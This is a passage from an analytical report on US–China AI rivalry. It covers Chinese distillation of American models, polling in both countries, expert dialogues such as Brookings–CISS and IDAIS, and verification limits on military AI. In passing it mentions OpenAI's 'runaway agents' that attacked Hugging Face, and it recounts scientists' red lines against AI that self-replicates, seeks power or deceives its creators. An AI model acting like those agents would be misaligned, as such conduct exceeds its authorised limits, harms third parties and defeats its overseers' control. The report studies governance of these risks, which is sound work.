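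His objection assumes that Chinese developers would keep their speed if American ones slowed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that much of their speed comes from following closely behind the Americans. Chinese laboratories train their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation, and copy methods that others have already paid to discover. The research group Epoch puts the average gap between the two countries' models at about seven months. The Institute for Progress calculates that America's advantage in computing power, about 16 to 1 between the top laboratories, should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation closes about half of that lead.

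If so, delaying the release of American models would slow Chinese laboratories too. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the gap might stay roughly the same. Limiting the computing power that American laboratories use in training would shrink the American lead more, though it probably wouldn't eliminate it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without waiting for a deal with China.

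The calculation is uncertain because evidence about distillation is scarce. American companies are also getting better at blocking it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data taken this way by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, Chinese progress will depend less on American releases, so withholding models will slow it less.

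A delay as short as Anthropic's poses a limited risk to the American lead. If every American laboratory waited six weeks and China did not slow down, a seven-month lead would shrink by about a fifth. Repeated delays would add up, so whether China also slows down matters more for a permanent rule than for one pause.

### The Chinese replies

Chinese state media portrayed the September proposal as an attempt to protect American dominance. Global Times said Amodei wanted to stifle China's development first and then open conditional talks on slowing down, according to Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*. The accusation had some basis, because Amodei had proposed the slowdown along with tighter limits on Chinese developers. In November, Amodei and OpenAI backed three export-control bills, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

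Days after the November essays, three senior Chinese figures discussed them at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who had put development above everything else, wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross its set limits, as The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reported.

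None of them dismissed the danger. Panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. The same problem had appeared in China's updated safety guidance in September, and Premier Li Qiang had warned in June of "losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. The disagreement is mainly about whether a general slowdown is the right response and who would gain from it.

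### What each side would need

American companies first need assurance about one another. OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious laboratories don't lose out to careless ones, and Congress could set them without China. An agreement with Beijing would have to satisfy a president who wants to stay ahead, and it would need verification. Amodei warned that if America limited itself and China broke the same limits, Beijing could gain geopolitical dominance. He has not said whether he would support a pause that China joined and both sides could check. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him to answer that question in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

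Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, so Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual agreement. A threat might make it harder for China to refuse, but it would also support the Chinese view that American safety proposals are a form of containment. China Daily, a state newspaper, has called for China to be included when the rules are written. Chinese companies would also want better access to chips, which the three bills would take away.

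These demands conflict on chips and on who leads, so an agreement on a general slowdown looks unlikely. A narrower agreement is easier to imagine. Amodei's waiting period and Gao's restrictions would both apply to AI that improves or redirects itself, and both Amodei and Gong want developers to report serious incidents. The two governments could start by adopting matching rules at home, with each side free to drop its rule if the other did. They would still need a way to check compliance inside private laboratories. Given Xue's warning, they would also need to agree on what happens when a developer crosses a limit by accident, including how soon it must stop work and tell the other country.

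## Surveys and public statements on how each side sees the other

Even a narrow agreement on self-improving AI would require each country to believe that the other intended to keep it. Pollsters in both countries asked about related beliefs in 2025 and 2026. American pollsters asked mostly about leading in AI, while Chinese pollsters asked mostly about what the United States wants.

### How much Americans want to lead

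The table compares a 2026 Pew Research Center poll with two polls from 2025. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes the first, a Gallup poll, and the second comes from RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025).

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US leads the world in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
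| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | 2025, national sample of adults | Is it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries? | 79% important |
| RAND | Spring 2025, 2,000 adults | How important is US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% gave 6 or more, 37% gave 10 |
| RAND | The same | How concerned would you be if China became the world leader, from 0 to 10? | 72% gave 6 or more, 38% gave 10 |

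Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but fewer than half feel strongly about it. In Pew's poll, 43 per cent called leadership extremely or very important. Adding those who called it "somewhat important" brings the figure to 77 per cent, close to Gallup's 79 per cent. The share who called it extremely or very important was 54 per cent among Republicans, 34 per cent among Democrats and 26 per cent among people under 30.

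Americans' answers about how far behind they are also depend on how the question is worded. When Pew asked which country was more advanced, 36 per cent chose China, 12 per cent chose the United States and 18 per cent chose neither, while a third weren't sure. In May 2026 YouGov asked people to rate each country's AI research compared with the rest of the world, and each country got an above-average rating from 48 per cent.

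RAND found that people who knew more about AI products cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China taking the lead. RAND attributes the worry to general views of China and says it has little to do with AI, though the finding is only a correlation. If RAND is right, an official dialogue explaining how Chinese laboratories test their models would do little to calm the American public, and better overall relations might do more.

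Americans can want their country to lead in AI and still favour rules that slow its development. In the Gallup poll, 80 per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. That question did not mention China, but one from the polling company Change Research did. It surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026, and a majority still preferred stricter regulation when it might give China the lead, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). Both questions were about American rules alone. A limit that China also accepted would put less of the American lead at risk and might be more popular, but neither poll tested that.

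American opinion on autonomous AI weapons depends on what rivals do. Vigers and Lall reported in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39 per cent supported developing these weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. When Gallup asked about their development if other nations built them first, support rose to 53 per cent and opposition fell to 32 per cent. This resembles the security dilemma and suggests that credible news of Chinese restraint could reduce public support for such weapons.

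### Warmer views of China during the gap in AI talks

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research institute, surveyed Americans on 10–21 July 2026, two months after Trump's visit to Beijing. Fifty-seven per cent favoured "friendly cooperation and engagement" with China, and 40 per cent preferred actively limiting its power (Kafura 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*). On a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), Americans rated China 39 on average, up from 26 in August 2024.

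The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) found a majority for cooperation in July 2025, fourteen months after the Geneva talks. The presidents didn't take up AI again until 2026, so the renewed dialogue can't have created that majority.

A May 2026 poll, described in NPR's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026), found that 62 per cent of American respondents opposed a large cut in trade with China, whereas majorities in 2020 and 2021 had supported a cut even if prices rose. The cost of living may explain this change. Respondents in 2026 also saw China as more of an economic threat than a military one, by 56 to 29 per cent.

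Despite this warmth, seven in ten people in the same poll wanted to ban American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. As GovAI's 2018 results suggested, a voter could easily welcome both the September agreement and the November chip rule.

In the Chicago Council's July survey, 51 per cent of Americans called AI a critical threat to the country's vital interests, while 41 per cent said the same of China's territorial ambitions (El Baz and Bach, 2026, *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks*). US–China talks about the shared dangers of AI would therefore address a fear that many Americans already have.

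### What Chinese respondents fear

The most detailed Chinese evidence comes from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) reports an online survey of 2,000 adults, conducted on 1–11 July and 5–11 September 2025. CISS set quotas for gender, age, region and urban or rural residence to match the census.

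About 79 per cent of respondents agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise. They could agree with more than one description of American strategy, but only 13 per cent thought Washington wanted healthy competition and 15 per cent that it wanted to cooperate for common prosperity. CISS listed a similar belief among its main findings in 2024. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, based on a 2025 survey with the Carter Center, found that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents did not consider the United States a friend.

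CISS also asked how threatening various problems were to China. These shares chose "relatively high" or "very high":

- strategic competition with the United States: 60 per cent
- a technological blockade and decoupling against China: 44 per cent
- AI used in nuclear, chemical and biological fields: 34 per cent
- uncontrolled general or super AI becoming a reality: 30 per cent

More people in the survey worried about being cut off from technology than about losing control of AI. American officials kept chip controls out of the September 2026 talks, so the agreement on incidents did not address the more common worry.

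Chinese views of the United States also seem to have improved in the survey. US favourability rose from 1.85 in 2024 to 2.38 in 2025 on a five-point scale, and the share who said relations had improved over the past year rose from 8 to 28 per cent. As in America, this happened without AI talks. The comparison is shaky because CISS added "neutral" and "don't know" options to some questions in 2025 and rescaled the older figures to match.

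China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity* reported the opposite trend, in which Chinese feeling towards the United States fell from 37 to 34 out of 100 in the second half of 2025. Both findings could be right, since CISS finished its interviews before that autumn's dispute over blacklists and rare earths.

News coverage can also change survey answers. CISS gave some respondents reports on trade before asking them to rate the United States out of 100. The average was 50 after neutral reports and 35 after negative ones, compared with 41 for respondents who read no report. Friendly coverage of a summit might raise such ratings even if the talks achieved little.

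CISS did not ask whether China should lead the world in AI, so its results can't be compared with the American results on whether people want their country to win. People in China may also be cautious about giving political opinions in an online survey.

### No poll followed the same people through a round of talks

None of these surveys polled the same people before and after a round of AI talks, so they describe threat perception in each country but cannot show that dialogue changed it.

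Pew Research Center could fill part of this gap by surveying the same people again. Its American Trends Panel consists of people recruited by random sampling who have agreed to take surveys regularly (Pew Research Center, 2025). Panel members answered the questions on AI leadership in June 2026, after the Beijing summit and before the Washington one. Pew could repeat those questions and ask whether members had heard of the September agreement. Any change in their answers might still be due to other events, such as OpenAI's disclosures about its runaway agents. The case for an effect would be stronger if people who knew about the agreement had changed their minds more than similar people who didn't.

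Officials, AI researchers and security specialists matter more to policy than the general public does, but they are harder to poll. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, which train many of China's future officials and engineers. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 per cent disagreed. The survey took place in April 2024, a month before the Geneva talks, so it could serve as a baseline if someone surveyed the same students again. The China–US Security Perceptions Project, whose results the Carnegie Endowment published, surveyed members of the Chinese elite as well as the public about trust in the United States. A similar project on AI, repeated after each session of the dialogue, would be more useful than another public poll.

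### Is China racing towards general AI?

Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, writes that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates many American policy discussions. Her essay appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection by Chinese scholars.

Researchers can test such claims by coding texts, or sorting them by how they describe AI. Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University did this in *Mainframes* (2020) for more than 4,000 English-language articles published over seven years. The number that presented AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell, which a count of the phrase "AI race" alone would not have shown.

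Statements in Chinese and English are harder to compare because some Chinese terms have more than one meaning. The word *jingsai* appears in the term for an arms race, but it is also the ordinary word for a school mathematics contest. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, or AI with many uses.

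China's aims in AI are disputed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that China is racing to build AGI, and that believing it is could help to bring such a race about. If he is right, the US is racing partly because it misunderstands China's aims, and talks could do a lot of good by correcting the mistake.

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University supports this view in the CISS collection. He says that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. In his account, the United States concentrates money and computing power on a few companies that build ever stronger models, while China spreads AI through factories, public services and computing networks, and treats general ability as something to build into the whole economy. A January 2026 plan, for example, is about AI in manufacturing.

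Some evidence points the other way. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which many translators rendered as AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was the company's first goal. Lu himself writes of China's "pathway toward AGI". The absence of a term is weak evidence in any case, because a government that wanted to catch up quietly would also avoid announcing it.

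The two sides of this dispute are partly talking about different things, because China could pursue AGI for its own reasons without racing, and a race for military advantage doesn't require an interest in AGI. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the collection, describes the military contest as a full race in which both countries invest faster because they fear falling behind. He writes that they may "win the race but lose security", and that each wants to gain an advantage as well as protect what it has. In Baliga and Sjöström's terms, each side would gain a lot from building alone, which makes reassurance less effective.

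The public evidence more strongly suggests that China wants to be among the leaders and fears being left behind than that it is in a state-led sprint to AGI. How Beijing allocates scarce computing power would be a stronger test than the language it uses. If it reserved most advanced chips for one or two laboratories training the largest models, while factories and ministries waited, Lu's description would be hard to defend.

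### Official words before and after the September agreement

The American government has begun to speak of cooperating with China on AI while still speaking of competition. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI. Two months later, Bessent said that America "must stay ahead".

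Beijing's public position has changed even less. At the Geneva talks in 2024, its delegation complained about American technology restrictions. On 12 November 2026, an editorial in China Daily welcomed the AI dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while limiting high-tech exports. The editorial argued that cooperation should come first and that competition should stay within bounds.

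The clearest change is that American officials now use the name "super intelligence" even for ordinary AI. Trump wrote after the summit that Xi "seemed to like" the name. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, Mint reported, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording". The new name could mislead researchers who code speeches, because a count of "super intelligence" would jump after September 2026 even if nobody's aims had changed.

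Leaders also choose their words for several audiences. In the Chicago Council's July survey, 63 per cent of Republicans who support Trump's Make America Great Again movement wanted to limit China's power, which gives him a reason to sound tough whatever he thinks privately. China's foreign ministry was responding to Washington and had a trade truce to protect. China Daily published its editorial in Chinese on social media, where few readers were likely to object to a complaint about American export limits.

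A statement is more informative when the speaker's own side would dislike it. Trump would be hurt politically if he told his supporters that Chinese laboratories test their models properly, as would a Chinese minister who told a domestic audience that some American chip controls had a reasonable safety purpose. Neither Trump nor any Chinese minister has said anything like this since September.

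## Expert dialogues and their influence on policy

Experts meeting in private can praise the other country's AI safety work at far less political risk than a minister would face, which is one reason to hold expert dialogues. American and Chinese specialists began meeting about military AI in 2019, four years before their presidents discussed the subject. Their meetings can affect the race only if what they learn reaches people who make policy or run AI companies.

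### The main series

The longest-running dialogue is between the Brookings Institution and CISS, the Tsinghua University centre whose opinion survey appeared in the previous section. Xiao Qian of CISS said at a public event in January 2025 that Brookings had proposed regular talks at a conference her centre held in July 2019 (Brookings, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, 2025). The first round took place in October 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister for foreign affairs, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the two sides, according to the South China Morning Post. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief earlier in Biden's presidency, later took over the American team.

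The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity set up by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, have paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). The teams discuss how AI identifies targets, how AI weapons can comply with international law, and how a machine's error might escalate a conflict. In their best-known publication, a glossary, they compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published for terms such as "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems", without trying to agree on common ones. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds and released three reports on terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues.

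The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists, mainly to discuss how advanced AI could escape human control. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in October 2023, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Yao and Zhang both work at Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, became an independent non-profit in 2025, as *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced. One of its funders, the American charity the Packard Foundation, lists grants of $300,000 for 2025 and $150,000 for 2026 in *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

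In a 2023 joint statement, these scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). In another, issued in Beijing in 2024, they proposed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power or deceives its creators. Later that year in Venice, they added that developers should have to show their domestic authorities that a system would not cross those lines (Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). They met in Shanghai in 2025 and held their fifth dialogue in London in 2026, where they signed a declaration on losing control of increasingly autonomous systems, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

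No leading laboratory is known to have adopted the one-third target. Adoption would have been the clearest case of an expert dialogue influencing investment. Anthropic gave other reasons when it moved staff to safety work in 2026.

In January 2024, the *Financial Times* revealed a third set of talks. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua and Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's summary of the story, *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, ran the meetings, and participants shared a concern about misinformation (IndraStra's *Secret Diplomacy Unveiled* (2024)). It is unclear who paid for the meetings. No joint statement or later round is publicly known.

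DailyAI reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent from Geneva, so the Americans did not meet the companies that lead much of Chinese development. Chinese companies do attend some wider meetings. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which came out of a scientific exchange that May, lists a contributor from Huawei.

No agreed list of expert dialogues exists. According to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, Chinese and Western groups had held a dozen since 2023, but the three series above account for at least 13. Others include one in Thailand that DefenseScoop (2024) covered.

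### How influence is supposed to travel

Chris Meserole, who helped found the Brookings series, said that if each side thinks the other doesn't understand how AI can fail, each expects its rival to rush out unsafe systems and has a reason to cut corners too. In the early rounds, both teams therefore wrote memos on how AI fails and exchanged them before meeting. Meserole said the memos undermined this reasoning and helped answer people who wanted to deploy military AI quickly.

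That would be a change in threat perception leading to a change in behaviour. But he named no official who changed course, and outsiders can't test the claim without such an official's memos or testimony.

Expert dialogues can also influence policy by developing shared vocabulary. Dong Ting of CISS said the teams learned where they perceived risks differently by comparing definitions of phrases such as "meaningful human control". Their shared glossary could help officials write alerts for the new incident channel, where one ambiguous word might make an accident sound like an attack. Officials would first have to adopt the glossary, and neither government has said it will.

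The organisers also tried to build personal trust by keeping the talks out of the press at first and leaving time for dinners and side conversations. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, wrote war games about accidents that could have been either country's fault. She put Americans and Chinese on the same team, whereas teams in Intelligence Rising compete with each other.

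Trust of this kind may not extend beyond the experts in the dialogue, since they can't decide whether their government deploys a weapon or restricts a chip.

Critics also doubt that Chinese participants can speak freely, since many work for state institutions, or that they know what China's military is doing. When a journalist asked the January 2025 panel how the two countries' military uses of AI compared, Schneider replied that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either side's military. She added that the United States had published policies on military AI and that the Americans were still waiting for China to do the same. An American participant could therefore learn what well-informed Chinese scholars think without learning much about the People's Liberation Army.

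Xiao replies that scholars can prepare for official talks while governments are not ready to hold them. Closeness to the state may also help, because a former vice-minister such as Fu is more likely than an independent academic to get a message to the leadership. The Chinese participants also don't all take the same position. Lu Chuanying told the 2025 panel that current methods would not lead to AGI, while Xiao said that other Chinese scientists strongly believed it was coming. But their openness about technology doesn't guarantee that they will be as open about weapons. Sun Chenghao of CISS recommends including retired officers in expert dialogues, which could bring them closer to the army.

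Ideas from these meetings must still reach serving officials. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a former American official who has taken part in the Brookings series, argued that governments lack the time for long studies and can adopt or disown the experts' ideas as they please. In China, some scientists have more direct access to officials. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced the China AI Safety and Development Association, a body close to the state, partly to scientists who raised concerns in the late 2010s and later joined international discussions. AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap* reported that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned a conference in Shanghai that July that self-improving AI could escape control. The speech doesn't show whether he gave the Politburo the same warning.

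Similar wording is weak evidence that expert dialogues influenced policy. In 2026, Xi Jinping spoke publicly of the risk of losing control of AI, his first known mention of it, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. IDAIS scientists had used the phrase two years earlier. But China had also signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, an intergovernmental statement that mentioned "unintended issues of control", and Chinese policy has long called for AI to be controllable. DigiChina also found it unclear whether China's leaders share safety researchers' specific worry that an AI system might pursue goals its developers did not intend.

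Participants who later enter government could take what they have learned with them. The best-known members of the Brookings series (Fu, Kahl, Edelman and Ryan Hass, who runs the institution's China centre), however, had all held office before they joined. They probably know whom to contact in government, but their careers do not show that any of the negotiators of 2024 or 2026 came from the dialogue.

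The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 are a rough test of all these routes. A month earlier, Brookings had written that the experts worked discreetly partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. Both governments called the Geneva meeting constructive, but Hass described it in 2026 as "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. If he is right, nine rounds of expert dialogue had not been enough to align the governments' expectations for the meeting. His judgment deserves some weight because it doesn't make his own project look good.

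### Tracing one idea: human control of nuclear weapons

The strongest candidate for an idea that travelled from experts to presidents is that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

| Date | What happened | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" | Government document |
| 5 April 2024 | Brookings reported that the two teams agreed humans must control the final decision | Organiser's article |
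| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi agreed on human control | Official statements |
| January 2025 | Kahl and Forrest linked the leaders' agreement to the dialogue | Participants' claims |
| June 2026 | Sun Chenghao credited the consensus to the two presidents | Chinese participant's essay |

The experts published their view seven months before the presidents announced theirs. Kahl said only that his team was proud to see the leaders endorse the principle. Forrest, whose foundation pays for the talks, credited the progress to the common glossary. The teams published that glossary in August 2024, four months after Brookings had reported their nuclear understanding, so its publication can't have produced the experts' agreement and could at most have helped officials afterwards.

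The principle was already Pentagon policy, so American officials did not need the dialogue to think of it. Kahl, who later led the American delegation, was the Pentagon's policy chief when it published the 2022 review. The idea may therefore have passed from the US government into the dialogue.

Beijing's reasons for accepting the principle remain unknown. Chinese participants may have told officials that the Americans were serious, or shown that the principle could be worded in a way China would accept. Government negotiators may also have secured Beijing's acceptance without the experts. Sun did not mention the experts when he described the presidents' consensus, even though his own centre co-runs the dialogue and would gain from the credit. But a Chinese scholar also has good reason to credit Xi, so the omission is only weak evidence that the experts had no influence.

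The dialogue probably helped to show that an agreement was possible, but nobody has shown that it caused one. A dated Chinese memo that cited the dialogue, or testimony from an official who had no part in it, would be much better evidence, but neither is public. Even if the dialogue did cause an agreement, the leaders' statement set no limit on how fast either country develops AI.

It is similarly hard to tell whether experts' proposals led to the incident channel. The scientists in Venice called for incident reporting in 2024, and Xiao proposed better communication about major AI incidents shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. American negotiators suggested the channel that September. But by then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which gave officials an obvious reason to want a channel regardless of what the experts had written.

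Most claims about influence come from people who run, fund or attend the dialogues. Brookings lists agreement on human control of nuclear decisions among the "significant contributions" of its dialogue series. An announcement of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, quotes a claim that many governments, including China's, have drawn on IDAIS statements in making policy. That claim is hard to check because the quoted sentence doesn't name a policy.

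The organisers also admit to disappointments. Xiao said in 2025 that tension between the two countries had limited progress and that new sanctions had made the talks harder. Xiao and Zhu's *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* called progress between 2019 and 2024 halting. An outside evaluator could assess the dialogues' influence better by interviewing the officials who received the experts' reports and comparing those reports with later government drafts.

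### What rivals can safely discuss

Expert dialogue might also give a rival useful knowledge. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the American research group IAPS, warned that participants could disclose AI capabilities that their governments want to keep secret. A few meetings a year may add little to this risk, because American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than those of any other two countries. That argument is weaker when participants have inside knowledge of a leading laboratory or a weapons programme.

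A better reply is to choose topics carefully, and two studies from 2025 suggest how. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects on which the two countries already hold similar views. They read 44 government and company documents in the original languages, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed. Two researchers then separately judged how far the countries' views overlapped on each subject and settled disagreements by discussion.

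| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot projects |

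Some of the agreement is shallower than it looks. Both countries want to test models for dangerous capabilities, for example, but in American documents this meant testing whether AI would make it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon. A Chinese state-linked test instead treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. In 2024, a Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft left this out.

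Siddiqui and colleagues propose that the governments address dangerous capabilities and the risk of terrorists or criminals obtaining powerful models. Standards bodies would work on reliability, companies would discuss watermarks, and experts would compare newer ideas, such as registering models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

The ranking is now dated because it relied heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues also acknowledge that the subjects two countries agree on are not necessarily the most valuable ones to discuss.

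*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether joint work in four areas would advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create openings for sabotage. Its assessments are based on examples rather than calculated scores. The table gives the main danger identified in each area and a way to reduce it.

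| Area | Main danger | Way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Inspectors learn about a data centre's equipment, or a rival hides a flaw in the method | Develop tools openly and reward people who find flaws |
| Shared protocols | A country steers the standards to its own advantage | Write down only what both sides already know |
| Shared infrastructure | A rival misuses or tampers with joint computing | Share general testing software instead |
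| Evaluations | Ways of drawing out a model's full abilities also strengthen the rival's models | Test for less sensitive faults, such as bias |

They judged that rivals could work together more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. This could make it harder for the two governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models, as Bessent hopes they will, because those methods may be among the more sensitive things to share.

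Both studies have authors from the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS and has an interest in finding suitable subjects for dialogue. Bengio, who helped found IDAIS, also co-wrote the second study. But both papers explain their criteria, so readers can check the reasoning case by case.

The easiest subjects to discuss may do little to slow the race. Americans and Chinese can agree that products should be reliable and still be just as afraid of falling behind. Verification matters more, because any agreed limit on laboratories would depend on it. Bucknall and colleagues think experts could work on measuring the computing power used to train a model without making anyone's AI more capable. Existing methods are at an early stage, however, and would have to withstand tampering. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and who should receive which details. The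 two governments need both agreements for their new channel, and experts could start drafting them without access to either country's military.

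## How military uses of AI limit what the talks can change

Experts can draft a form for reporting incidents without seeing any weapons, but verifying an agreement on military AI would require letting a rival inspect them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) identified this need to expose weapons to a rival as the main reason states so seldom limit their arms.

### Inspections that reveal too much

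Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state can prove that it is keeping an agreement by giving inspectors enough access. But inspectors who search a base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. Inspections therefore have to be close enough to catch cheating without giving the inspecting state a military advantage.

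In the model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. The second state offers a reward, such as a more generous settlement of their disputes, for as long as the first stays unarmed. In an invented example, secret work has a 20 per cent chance of producing the weapon in any one period. The work leaves the state 1 unit worse off, and success would leave it 25 units better off than if the deal simply collapsed. The expected gain from cheating is then 0.2 × 25 − 1, or 4.

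A cheating state loses its reward if the weapon appears, since everyone then knows about it, or if the other side catches the work in progress. If the reward is 10, the weapon has a 20 per cent chance of appearing, and spies have a 10 per cent chance of catching the work otherwise, the expected loss is (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) × 10, or 2.8, so the state cheats. The table shows what happens when the state also admits inspectors.

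| Monitoring | Chance of catching secret work | Largest reward on offer | Expected loss from cheating | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies only | 10% | 10 | 2.8 | No |
| Inspectors see only the forbidden weapon | 50% | 10 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Inspectors also see other defences | 50% | 5 | 3.0 | No |
| Inspectors see almost everything | 90% | 4 | 3.7 | No |

The reward shrinks in the last two rows because knowing a state's defences makes attacking it more attractive. The inspecting state will keep the deal only if peace is worth at least as much to it as an attack, so it can offer the inspected state less. More inspection therefore makes cheating riskier but also reduces the reward for complying.

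Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive searches for weapons of mass destruction even though it no longer had any, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspectors could therefore never reassure the world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, governments had the most success in limiting large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

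### What an inspector of military AI would see

This trade-off is more severe when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, because inspectors need closer access to tell them apart. It is also more severe when armed forces and companies use the technology widely, because closer access then reveals more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but it stands apart from the rest of the economy and the army, so many states have let inspectors in. Space technology also has both civilian and military uses, but it isn't separate in this way. In 1978 the Carter administration set out to ban anti-satellite weapons, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans regarded the shuttle as civilian but couldn't find an acceptable way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration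 told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might disclose too much. Later talks failed for similar reasons.

AI is closer to space technology than to enriched uranium in how hard it is to inspect for military use, though the difficulty varies by system. A targeting model, for example, searches drone and satellite pictures for likely targets, using much the same methods as software that counts cars or checks crops. To know what the model was for, an inspector would have to examine its training pictures and results. Those would show which of the inspector's country's vehicles the army can recognise, and that country could then disguise them. The army could also show the inspector one version and run another.

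Inspectors could count drones, measure their range and look for warheads. But a drone that waits for a person to approve each strike may have the same hardware as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. Combat would provide some evidence, but only after an attack. If a drone keeps choosing new targets after jamming has cut its radio link, no person is approving its strikes.

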